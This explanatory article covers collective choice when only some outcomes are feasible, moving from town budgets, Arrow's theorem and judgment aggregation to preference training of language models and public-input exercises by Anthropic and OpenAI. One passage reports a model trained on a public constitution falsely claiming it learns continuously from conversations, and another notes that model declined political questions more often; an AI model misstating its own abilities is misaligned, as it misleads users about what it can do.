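# Collective choice when only some outcomes are feasible: representing preferences against what can be reached

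## Why the most representative outcome may be out of reach

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one collective decision. The Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda worked on the problem in eighteenth-century France, and the field grew rapidly in the twentieth century with Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Much of the theory concerns how to count preferences fairly, but a group sometimes cannot carry out the option that best reflects its members' preferences.

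Suppose a town asks its 100 residents about three projects of equal importance and equal cost: a library, a bus route and a playground. Seventy residents want the library, 60 want the bus route and 55 want the playground. Building all three matches 185 of the 300 answers (61.7%), the most of any package, because a majority wants each project. But the town can afford at most two. The best package it can afford is the library and the bus route (yes, yes, no), which matches 70 + 60 + 45 = 175 answers, or 58.3%.

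Each of the eight possible packages is an *outcome*, something the group could end up with. The seven packages the town can afford make up the *feasible set*. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns people's preferences into one collective outcome or ranking. In the example, the rule is to pick the feasible package that agrees with the most answers. In *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) calls a feasible set a *candidate space* when its members are full lists of answers on many issues. His examples include mutually compatible building projects, bodies of law, and the behaviours a language model can show.

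The gap of 3.3 percentage points between the best conceivable outcome (61.7%) and the best feasible one (58.3%) is the *approximation error*. No amount of polling would remove it. A different loss appears if the town asks only some of its residents. Suppose it picks 20 at random, and 14 want the library, 11 the bus route and 12 the playground. The same rule now returns the library and the playground, which agrees with only 55% of the answers of all 100 residents. The gap between this package and the best feasible one, by coincidence also 3.3 points, is the *estimation error*. More money would shrink the approximation error. A larger sample would usually shrink the estimation error, but Qiu proves that the sample needed to keep estimation reliable grows with the complexity of the feasible set.

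### What "representative" can mean

The figures above measure representativeness by average agreement. Write w₁, w₂ and w₃ for the weights of the three issues, which add up to 1, and m₁(C), m₂(C) and m₃(C) for the shares of residents who agree with package C on each issue. Average agreement is then

U(C) = w₁m₁(C) + w₂m₂(C) + w₃m₃(C).

Qiu calls this quantity population utility. It depends on the weights. If the playground mattered more than twice as much as each of the other projects, the library and the playground would overtake the library and the bus route. It also treats each answer separately, so a resident who wants the bus route only if the library goes ahead cannot say so. Stanford University's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, describes such preferences as not *separable*, because whether one more project is welcome depends on what is already in the package.

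Another approach evaluates the rule rather than scoring individual outcomes. Theorists set conditions, or *axioms*, that any acceptable rule should meet, then ask which rules meet them. The most familiar is *Pareto optimality*: if everyone prefers a to b, the collective ranking puts a above b. For instance, if all 100 residents preferred the library to the playground, a rule that ranked the playground higher would fail. Limits on feasibility complicate even this condition. If all 100 residents wanted all three projects, the town could still build only two, so the condition has to compare packages that are both affordable.

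Average agreement can also hide how well an outcome serves particular groups. Many different towns could produce the totals of 70, 60 and 55. In one of them, 30 residents want only the playground. Of the other 70, all want the library, 60 want the bus route and 25 want the playground. The table gives each group's agreement with three packages.

| Package (library, bus route, playground) | Affordable | All 100 residents | The 70 | The 30 |
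|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | no | 61.7% | 73.8% | 33.3% |
| yes, yes, no | yes | 58.3% | 83.3% | 0% |
| yes, no, yes | yes | 55.0% | 50.0% | 66.7% |

The budget limit lowers the town's average by 3.3 points, but the larger group gains from it. The smaller group goes from one answer in three to none. A measure of *groups' shares* compares how much of the outcome each group gets with the group's size, and the package with the highest average may score poorly on it. Proportional rules differ on whether 30% of the residents are entitled to one of two projects.

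### Majorities, points and Arrow's theorem

*Majority rule* is straightforward on a single yes/no question. If 60 residents vote for a bus route and 40 vote against it, the route wins. With three options, majority rule can fail to give any ranking. Suppose voter 1 ranks the options A, B, C, voter 2 ranks them B, C, A, and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B. Then two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

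This is a *Condorcet cycle*. Whichever option the group picks, a majority would rather have another. If one option turns out to be impossible, the cycle disappears, but the winner depends on which option that is. Without C the majority chooses A, without A it chooses B, and without B it chooses C, even though no one's preferences have changed.

The *Borda count* avoids cycles by giving each option a score, which is the number of other options it beats on each voter's list, summed over voters. *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (Arrow, 1950) gives an example in which two voters rank four candidates in the order x, y, z, w and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x gets 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 points, z gets 5, y gets 4 and w gets 2, so x wins. All three voters prefer x to y, and the Borda count ranks x above y, as Pareto optimality requires.

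Voting rules that all look reasonable can elect different winners from the same votes. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options, in which 4 voters rank A > B > C, 4 rank A > C > B, 9 rank B > C > A, 4 rank C > A > B, and 2 rank C > B > A. The Borda count elects C, with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff, which removes the option with the fewest first places and counts again, drops C and elects A by 12 votes to 11. Majorities also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and ranked pairs resolves this cycle by ignoring the narrowest victory, A over B, so it elects B.

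Arrow's way out of comparing rules one at a time was to ask which rules satisfy a short list of conditions. The modern form of the list, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out, has five:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
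- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

*Arrow's theorem* states that, with more than two options, no rule satisfies all five conditions. Arrow's 1950 list had two other conditions in place of the Pareto condition. The first was that an option must not fall in the collective ranking when it rises in individual ones. The second was that no collective preference may be fixed regardless of what people want. Together with independence, these two conditions imply the Pareto condition.

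The case of two people and three options shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose neither person's ranking has ties, and person 1 gets their way against person 2 on some pair, say x over y. Let person 1 rank the options x, y, z and person 2 rank them y, z, x. The collective ranking puts x above y by assumption and y above z because both people do, so it must put x above z. Only person 1 prefers x to z, so by independence person 1 gets their way on x over z wherever either person ranks y. Repeating the step with other options extends this to every pair, which makes person 1 a dictator.

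In the other case, neither person ever prevails, so the collective ranking has a tie wherever the two disagree. Suppose person 1 ranks the options x, y, z and person 2 ranks them z, x, y. They disagree about x and z and about y and z, so x ties with z and z ties with y. It follows that x ties with y, which violates the Pareto condition because both people prefer x to y.

Most practical rules, including the Borda count, violate independence. If the first two voters in Arrow's four-candidate example move y to last place and change nothing else, x and z now tie at 7 points each, even though nobody has changed their mind about x and z. Arrow defended independence with a different story, in which a candidate dies after the vote. If y dies and the remaining three candidates are scored afresh, x and z tie at 4, although every voter had ranked y below x. Critics have replied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia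 of Philosophy reports, that this story does not illustrate independence, because a candidate's death changes the feasible set and leaves preferences as they were, while independence concerns changes in preferences over a fixed set of options.

In Arrow's framework, the group ranks all conceivable options once, then on each occasion chooses the highest-ranked option that is feasible. His theorem rules out a satisfactory ranking at the first step, before feasibility is considered. Qiu proves related theorems for rules that can return only some collective rankings, and the shape of that feasible set determines whether the conflict arises.

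### Limits on outcomes, on preferences and on information

The literature uses the word "restricted" in several senses, which an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy helps to distinguish. Three bears must agree on the temperature of one pot of porridge. Papa bear prefers hot to warm and warm to cold. Mama bear has the reverse order. Baby bear likes warm best, then hot, then cold. Their preferences are *single-peaked*, which means the options lie on a line and each bear has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction.

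When preferences have this form and the number of voters is odd, majority rule never produces a cycle, as Duncan Black showed in 1948. The winner is the median voter's favourite, here Baby bear's warm porridge. Restricting what preferences people may hold in this way makes the task easier. Many impossibility theorems no longer apply under such restrictions, according to the survey by Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022). Arrow's condition of unrestricted domain concerns only the variety of preferences, so it can hold in full even when the group has just two options.

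Now suppose the stove has only two settings, so the porridge can be hot or cold but not warm. The bears' preferences are the same as before. Hot beats cold by two to one, although Mama and Baby would both rather have warm. This restriction on outcomes keeps most of the bears from getting what they prefer, even if everyone's preferences are known and orderly.

Finally, suppose the stove works but only Mama bear is home when the cook asks. The cook serves cold porridge. Warm porridge was feasible, and the bears' combined preferences would have led the cook to it, but the cook knew only Mama bear's. Asking more bears would solve this problem but would not fix a broken stove. The town in the first example has both problems, since it can build only two projects and may hear from only 20 residents.

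### Training a language model on preferences

The same combination arises when developers train language models on human judgements using reinforcement learning from human feedback. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the standard procedure in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developers use these comparisons to fit a *reward model*, a function r that gives each response one score. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers response y to response y′ is 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))), so equal scores mean even odds and a wider gap means a larger expected majority. The developers then adjust the language model's *policy*, which assigns a probability to each response for each prompt. They train it to increase the average reward minus a penalty for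 moving away from the *reference policy*, the policy before preference training. If annotators disagree because they value different things, fitting one score per response aggregates their preferences. The outcome is then a policy, the feasible set consists of the policies that training can produce, and the annotators are a small sample of the people whose preferences matter.

Halpern and colleagues show that, in an idealised case, the fitted rewards rank the responses to a prompt exactly as a Borda count would. In this case, developers know the population's preference between every pair of responses, and each response can have any score independently of the others. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random competitor. A real reward model scores all responses with one set of parameters, so changing the score of one response can change the scores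 of others, and the guarantees of the Borda count may no longer hold.

The town can work out its feasible set from a price list. Conitzer and colleagues point out that for a language model it is harder even to say what the options are, because they could be settings of the network's parameters, single responses, or probability distributions over responses. Parameter settings are too numerous and too opaque for anyone to compare. Single responses are easy to compare, but a preference between two answers to one prompt doesn't determine how the model should respond to the next. Even after developers choose to treat whole ways of behaving as the options, they still have to find out which ones training can produce.

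## Deciding which outcomes count as feasible

The town found its feasible set by adding up prices, but somebody had first set the budget. An organiser may call an outcome infeasible because it is self-contradictory, unaffordable or illegal, because nobody knows how to bring it about, or because the organiser does not want it.

| Source of the limit | In the town | For a language model | What would lift it |
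|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Building the library and building nothing | A reply entirely in French and entirely in English | Nothing |
| Resources | Money for only two projects | The cost of training | More money |
| Law | A planning rule that protects the playground site | A ban on sexual material involving minors | New legislation |
| Technique | A street too narrow for a bus | A behaviour that training cannot yet produce | Better methods, if they exist |
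| Policy | A council that wants no building work in an election year | A developer's refusal to help with political persuasion | The organiser's own decision |

Only the limits of logic apply to everyone at all times. Shortages of money or technical knowledge are also facts about the world, but they can change, and the law restricts a town council more than it restricts a parliament. The organiser's own policy is a preference, but once it is included in the definition of the feasible set, it affects the vote exactly as a lack of money would.

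Dietrich and List (2009), in *The problem of constrained judgment aggregation*, call such limits exogenous, meaning they come from outside the vote. For example, judgments on budget items must respect the budget, and a court's judgments in a breach-of-contract case must respect the doctrine that action and obligation are together necessary and sufficient for liability. Their model represents both limits as propositions that the group's decisions must be consistent with, although a larger budget would loosen the first and only a change in the law would alter the second.

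Real lists of limits also mix legal requirements with choices. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, sets out how its models should behave in its Model Spec. According to the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the document's platform rules take priority over instructions from developers and users. They require compliance with applicable laws, ban sexual content involving minors, allow erotica and gore only in appropriate contexts, and forbid help with the targeted manipulation of political views. The ban on sexual content involving minors matches the law in most countries, while the rules on erotica and political manipulation are largely OpenAI's choice.

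### Limits on ballots and limits on outcomes

Judgment aggregation is the branch of social choice theory that studies how to combine people's yes/no answers to logically related questions. Most work in the field imposes the same requirements on each person's answers and on the group's. *Judgment Aggregation with Rationality and Feasibility Constraints* (Endriss, 2018) separates these requirements. A *rationality constraint* determines which ballots a reasonable person could submit, and a *feasibility constraint* determines which outcomes the rule may return.

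His example is a council of five that can fund at most two of three projects. Councillors judge each project on its merits and don't have to think about the budget, but each wants to please some group of voters, so it would be irrational for a councillor to reject all three.

| | School repairs | Summer of culture | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Councillor 2 | no | no | yes |
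| Councillor 3 | yes | no | yes |
| Councillor 4 | yes | yes | no |
| Councillor 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Votes in favour | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Every ballot is rational, but a majority approves each of the three projects, and the council cannot afford all three. Under the town's rule, which Endriss also suggests, the school with the summer of culture ties with the school with the car park, each package matching 9 of the 15 answers. He notes that a council might prefer the package with the car park, because the other goes against councillor 2 on every question.

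Rationality can also be a stricter requirement than feasibility. Endriss imagines one law that subsidises local health education and another that gives tax breaks to international fast-food chains. It might be irrational for one person to support both, but a group could accept both as a compromise.

Asking voters to stay within the budget does not always keep the outcome within it. Suppose the budget covers any two of three projects, but not all three, and three councillors each back a different pair. Every ballot is affordable, but each project gets two votes out of three, so the majority approves all three projects and the outcome exceeds the budget.

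Endriss proves that, with an odd number of voters, majority voting always produces a feasible outcome exactly when two conditions hold. First, every ballot that the rationality constraint allows must itself be feasible. Otherwise all the voters could submit the same infeasible ballot, and it would win. Second, any requirement that the feasibility constraint places on three or more questions jointly must follow from a requirement on ballots that involves at most two questions. The limit is two because any two majorities share at least one voter, while three majorities may have no voter in common. For example, if no ballot may approve both the library and the bus route, the two cannot both win, because the shared voter would have had to approve both.

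If a town can afford only one project and each ballot names at most one, majority voting on each project will never select more than the town can afford, although it may select none. But if the town can afford two projects out of three, the vote can select all three even when each ballot names at most two.

Logical requirements can fail in the same way. Endriss and Grandi (2016), in *Graph Aggregation*, consider a rule that accepts every comparison made by at least one person. If one person reports only that x beats y, and another reports only that y beats z, the combined list contains both comparisons but not the one they imply, that x beats z. Neither person's list had this fault, so an organiser who has checked every ballot still has to check the outcome.

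### The status quo as an option

People voting on a single proposal can keep things as they are by voting no, but a vote on several proposals often leaves that option out. Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, argue that the status quo should always be on the ballot. If a government offers three sites for a relocated hospital and no way to keep the present one, it has already decided that the hospital will move. In their view, such a list gives the people who set up the vote a veto over the status quo.

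They illustrate the danger with an example from earlier work by Richelson. Nine voters rank three proposals, a, b and c, and the status quo, s:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | a, s, b, c |
| 4 | c, s, a, b |
| 2 | b, s, c, a |

If the option with the most first places wins, c wins with four, although five of the nine voters prefer the status quo to c. The status quo also beats a by 6 votes to 3 and b by 7 to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner on the full list. The closed list, which omits it, has no Condorcet winner, because majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. The status quo won't always beat every alternative, but here the group could learn that it does only if voters were allowed to rank it.

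Shapiro and Talmon go further than adding an option. In their model the rule takes the present state as a separate input, and each voter may have a different ranking for each possible present state. In one version, a voter's gain from moving from state s to state s′ is

T(s, s′) = U(s′) − U(s) − d(s, s′),

where U measures how much the voter likes a state and d is the cost of the transition. Suppose a resident values a hospital at the north site at 10 and one at the south site at 8, and moving it costs 5 on the same scale. If the hospital is in the south, moving it north gives 10 − 8 − 5 = −3, so she would leave it there. If it is already in the north, she would leave it there too. Her tastes are the same in both cases, but her ranking of the sites depends on where the hospital is.

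The argument assumes that the status quo can continue. A council whose lease on the hospital building is about to end cannot offer residents the option of staying, and listing it would repeat the mistake of listing an unaffordable package. In such a case, the organiser has to show that the status quo is ending. In the library example, building nothing is feasible, and including it is harmless because it matches 115 of the 300 answers (38.3%), the fewest of any package.

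### How the choice of set changes the winner

In the town described earlier, 70 residents want the library, 60 the bus route and 55 the playground. The votes and the rule stay the same, and only an official's rulings change.

| Ruling in addition to the budget limit | Packages left | Winner | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | Library and bus route | 58.3% |
| The library and the bus route need the same road closed, so they can't be built together | 6 | Library and playground | 55.0% |
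| The town should build only one project at a time | 4 | Library | 51.7% |
| The library site is unsuitable | 4 | Bus route and playground | 48.3% |
| Neither the library nor the bus route is ready | 2 | Playground | 41.7% |

Two rulings are enough to make the playground the only project built, even though it is the least popular and everyone reports their preferences truthfully and counts the votes correctly. The ruling on the road closure might be a fact of engineering, while the ruling that only one project can be built at a time sounds more like a policy, but no one can tell from the ballots whether a ruling is a fact or a policy.

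With average agreement, the official can change the result only by excluding the winner, because a package's score doesn't depend on what else is on the list. Under some other rules, excluding a losing option can also change the result. In the 23-voter example from Conitzer and colleagues, the Borda count elects C and puts A last. If an organiser struck A from the ballot as hopeless, the Borda count would elect B, because 13 voters prefer B to C and 10 prefer C to B. Under this rule, excluding a certain loser therefore needs as good a reason as excluding a favourite.

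The structure of the feasible set can also determine how strong a principle is. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, finds this for the principle that society should defer to a person when only that person's outcome is at stake. Suppose the town must split a fixed grant between two residents and spend all of it. Changing one resident's share then changes the other's, so no choice concerns one resident alone and the principle never applies. If the town may leave part of the grant unspent, the principle can apply again.

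### Who should do the screening

In participatory budgeting, residents propose and vote on public projects, but they often lack the information to judge which proposals are feasible. They may not know what a bus route costs or whether a site is contaminated, and some harms are hard for any one participant to see because they appear only when thousands of people use the same service. If each resident has one vote, someone who votes for a swimming pool that the city cannot build has no vote left for a project that it can. City staff therefore commonly check proposals for cost and legality before the vote.

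But the staff who check feasibility may also have to carry out the winning project, and they may prefer some projects to others. Outsiders cannot easily dispute an engineer's estimate. Early screening also loses information, because a council that removed the playground before the vote would never learn how much support there was for finding the extra money.

These objections apply more to some rulings than to others. Experts have a good claim to decide whether a road can carry a bus, but not whether the town should avoid building work in an election year. An organiser can let experts estimate costs and risks, leave the policy limits to elected representatives or to the participants, and allow people to appeal against either kind of ruling. Two attempts to let the public shape the behaviour of language models show how hard it is to separate the two.

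### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

Constitutional AI is a method of training a language model on a written list of principles, called a constitution. In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in technology, asked members of the American public to help write one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process in unusual detail.

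The researchers recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. Participants voted on short statements on Polis, an online platform for collecting opinions, and could add their own after voting on 30. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start.

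| Stage | What was left | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | 1,127 statements | Participants |
| Moderation | 275 statements | Researchers |
| Selection by agreement | Statements containing 95 ideas | Participants' votes, with a cut-off set by researchers |
| Merging and rewording | 75 principles | Researchers |

The moderators removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. Their paper gives no count for each category, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 1,127 statements to 275 came from cleaning up the list and how much from excluding views.

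The researchers removed some statements as irrelevant, including demands that the AI report illegal activity and that it keep up with current events. They reasoned that the model could not report anything, and that up-to-date news needs mechanisms beyond a change to the constitution. This is a limit of their method. A developer can connect a language model to a search engine, so a demand that was infeasible for people writing a constitution could be feasible for people designing a product.

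The researchers next used the votes to cut statements. Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of each group that would agree with it. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would narrowly fail, with a score of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One with 95% support in one group and 40% in the other would score 0.38. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Widely shared principles do prevail, but multiplying the shares also lets either group block a statement that the other supports. Unlike a proportional rule, it gives neither group a share of the principles.

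The researchers kept 95 ideas from the public because Anthropic's existing constitution had 95. They had not changed the training algorithm, so they expected training to be more likely to succeed if the two documents were similar in length and density. This limit was a precaution, as no experiment had shown that training would fail with more ideas, such as 120. The median statement scored 0.70, and more than half of the 275 statements fell below the cut-off.

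Merging the statements involved more judgement. Three people independently grouped similar statements, then settled their differences by discussion. Six statements about harm became three. Merging was meant to stop an idea from gaining weight merely because many people had submitted it. Anthropic's own constitution, however, uses the word "harmless" six times, and one could argue that an idea submitted by many people deserves more weight.

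Finally, the researchers turned each statement into an instruction for choosing between two responses. One participant wrote "Never sexually harass". The moderators expanded this into a full sentence about the AI and its users, and the constitution has a principle to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment". The researchers tried to change the wording as little as possible, but the training format required a comparison, so an absolute ban on conduct became a preference based on how the two responses might be viewed. Anthropic (2023) published the resulting 75 principles in a comparison with its own constitution.

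Some principles passed the screening even though the model could not live up to them. One favors the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When the researchers asked the model trained on the public constitution whether it could learn new things, it replied that it was designed to learn and improve continuously. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution replied, correctly, that its knowledge came from its training and did not change with new experiences. This is a single exchange, but it shows how training on an infeasible principle can lead a model to claim an ability that training could not give it, in this case learning from conversations, which violates the same constitution's principles on honesty.

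Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that no one had yet studied how closely such models follow individual principles. On a benchmark drawn from opinion surveys, which tests this only indirectly, the model trained on the public's principles unexpectedly represented every US political group 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the model trained on Anthropic's. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public's model declined to answer political questions more often, since participants had asked for impartiality.

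### Public input to OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI instead started with a document already in force. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and in August 2025 the company published the results of a larger exercise. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on about 1,000 English-reading participants living in 19 countries, with roughly a third in the United States.

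Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen, ranked four responses to each, and explained the ranking, but did not comment on the Model Spec itself. OpenAI generated three of the responses to cover a range of realistic opinions and took the fourth from its GPT-4o model. Participants could also write their own criteria for a good response, but they could not add a response of their own. On Polis, by contrast, participants had written most of the options themselves.

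To find where the public disagreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a model rank the same responses according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The accuracy of this figure depends on how well the model interpreted the Spec, and OpenAI points out that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation.

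Researchers and a separate automated process then turned the largest disagreements into proposed changes, which went through internal review. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others to later work, and set others aside "based on principle or feasibility". The reasons that the reviewers weighed were of several kinds:

- whether the model could reliably infer a user's intent;
- whether a permissive rule could enable manipulation on a mass scale;
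- whether a proposal fitted the company's safety policy and practical limits on deployment;
- whether it fitted product changes already under way.

The question about intent is technical, and tests could help answer it. The question about manipulation combines a forecast with a judgement about how much risk to accept. Safety policy and product plans are largely OpenAI's own decisions. If OpenAI refused a participant's proposal, the participant would need to know which of these reasons applied, since only some of them would still hold if a different organisation ran the model.

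OpenAI had a serious argument for not simply adopting what people preferred. Participants judged one conversation at a time, so they might reasonably prefer a persuasive political message in a single reply without considering what would happen if someone requested a million of them. OpenAI says they also judged erotica without having to weigh children's safety or emotional reliance on the model. This is the most convincing argument for expert screening, because no participant could see these effects in the examples.

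Participants' disagreements with the Model Spec clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The platform rules cover both political manipulation and erotica, and OpenAI states that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy, especially platform-level rules. This screening therefore seems to have given public input the least chance of changing the rules in some of the areas where participants disagreed with them most. OpenAI also did not take the final proposals back to the participants, so nobody checked whether the changes it adopted were the ones they had meant.

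The two exercises treated the status quo differently. Anthropic's participants voted on new rules one by one, and nobody asked them whether they would rather keep the existing constitution. OpenAI kept its existing rule unless a proposal survived the review. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in, so how it handles refused proposals will matter again.

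### What an organiser should publish

Before people vote, an organiser should publish the feasible set, or the test for membership if the set is too large to list. The organiser should also record who drew up the set and whether keeping things as they are was an option. If staff reworded a proposal, the original should appear next to the final version.

Huang and colleagues did much of this. They published both constitutions, their table of merged statements, examples of what they left out, and their anonymised data and code. OpenAI released a dataset of the public's responses. A complete record would also list each exclusion, the kind of limit that caused it, and what it would take to remove that limit. If the organiser collected preferences on the excluded options, it should publish those too. The town's list of exclusions would be short while the ruling on the road closure is in force.

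| Excluded | Decided by | Kind of limit | What would lift it | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three projects | Council | Resources | Money for a third project | 61.7% |
| Library and bus route | Roads engineer | Technique | A way to build both without closing the same road | 58.3% |

The winner is then the library and the playground, at 55.0%. A resident who reads the list can see that the road closure lowers the town's average agreement as much as the budget does, and can ask the engineer whether the bus route could use another street.

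## Which behaviours a language model can be trained to adopt

Nobody can list every policy that training might produce. Preference training usually explores only part of the feasible set, because it penalises policies for moving away from the reference policy, learns only from responses that annotators have compared, and starts from a network that pretraining has already shaped.

### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

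Suppose training could set the probability of each response to a prompt separately. In the notation of Halpern and colleagues, it would choose the probabilities π(y) that maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − (1/β) Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where r(y) is the reward of response y and π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference policy. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved. It is zero when the two policies agree, and infinite if the new policy gives a response that the reference policy never gives. A larger β means a weaker penalty. Some papers use β for the weight of the penalty itself, so their β is the reciprocal of this one.

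*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation introduces a multiplier λ for that condition and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − (1/β)(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z,

where Z is the same for every response and makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response's new probability is therefore proportional to its reference probability times exp(β × reward).

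Suppose β = 2 and a response's reward is 1 higher than that of every alternative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, about 73% of annotators would prefer it to any one alternative. Training multiplies its odds by e² ≈ 7.39. If its probability starts at 10%, it rises to 0.739/(0.739 + 0.9), or about 45%. If it starts at 0.1%, it rises only to about 0.7%, although annotators prefer the response just as strongly, and if it starts at zero, it stays at zero.

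Ties show the influence of the reference policy even more clearly. Suppose annotators are evenly split between two answers, and the reference policy gives one a probability of 10% and the other 0.1%. The two answers get equal rewards, so after training the first is still 100 times as likely as the second, whatever the value of β.

The penalty allows any policy whose responses all have nonzero probability under the reference policy. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to moving towards the optimum above, and that a suitable reward can place this optimum at a chosen target. But a reward fitted to people's comparisons may not be large enough to do this. With β = 2, the response at 0.1% would need a reward advantage of about 3.45 to reach 50%, which means that 97% of annotators would have to prefer it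 to any alternative.

More comparisons would make the reward estimates more accurate without changing this arithmetic. Weakening the penalty does change it, but Halpern and colleagues warn that this also magnifies errors in the reward. If the reward model overrates a response by 0.5, the error multiplies that response's odds by 2.7 at β = 2 and by 33 at β = 7. Developers can also make the trained policy the new reference and train again, as *ARMOR* (2026) does in one phase of its experiments. With an unchanged reward, this has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

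Another option is to reverse the divergence. *ARMOR* points out that the usual penalty applies when a policy gives responses that are unlikely under the reference policy, but not when it drops valid ones. If the reference policy splits evenly between two answers, a policy that always gives the same one has a divergence of only log 2 (about 0.69). The divergence would be infinite if the two policies were swapped in the formula. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum for this reversed penalty, which in the notation above is π(y) = π_ref(y)/(β(λ − r(y))). The table compares the two penalties for a response with a reward advantage of 1.

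| Before training | Usual penalty, β = 2 | Usual penalty, β = 7 | Reversed penalty, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 99% | 59% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 52% | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

In theory, the reversed penalty lets a response that started at zero probability become common, but training can't reward a response it never encounters, so someone would have to supply an example. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* proves that a large enough gap in reward still concentrates nearly all the probability on one strategy under this penalty, so variety isn't guaranteed. A response that starts at 10% passes 95% once its reward advantage reaches about 9, compared with about 2.6 under the usual penalty.

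*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the loss of variety to maximising average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, so that outcomes end up with probabilities proportional to their rewards. Two answers with rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 would then appear 60% and 40% of the time, whereas maximising average reward without a penalty would always produce the first. If the rewards equalled the shares of people who favour each answer, the model would reproduce those shares.

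All these formulas assume that training can adjust each response independently. A larger model may come closer to this, but even in that ideal case the optimum under the usual penalty has the same limit at any size. A larger model can help only if its reference policy already gives the neglected responses more probability.

### What annotators get to compare

A response that is rare under the reference policy is also rare in the data. When four responses are sampled independently, a response with a probability of 10% appears at least once 34% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.1% only 0.4% of the time. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers only secular replies,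 annotators can't reveal this difference, however many take part.

The researchers measured how much the models' answers leave out by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose one of four responses to each. The researchers prepared three of the responses, one for each end of a value dimension and a balanced one between them. The fourth was the default answer of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

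The analysis used two dimensions that describe much of the variation in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values. A choice scored 1 if it favoured secular or self-expression values, 0 if it favoured traditional or survival values, and 0.5 if it was the balanced response. In each country, people's average scores clustered around the balanced position, but substantial numbers of people fell in all four quadrants.

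Then 21 models answered the same prompts. GPT-4o placed their answers on the same scale. In tests, its labels had matched the researchers' in 80% to 91% of cases. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular and self-expressive quadrant. Only 41% of the human scores were at least as high as the lowest model scores on both dimensions. The tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models' answers shifted towards traditional and survival values.

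This uniformity also appears in the sets of responses that annotators compare. On average across the models, a set of four sampled answers included a traditional one 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks words, didn't consistently raise these rates. The researchers then used *negatively correlated sampling*, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They asked one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". Its sets included a traditional answer 60% of the time and a survival-oriented one 53% of the time, although the prompt mentioned neither.

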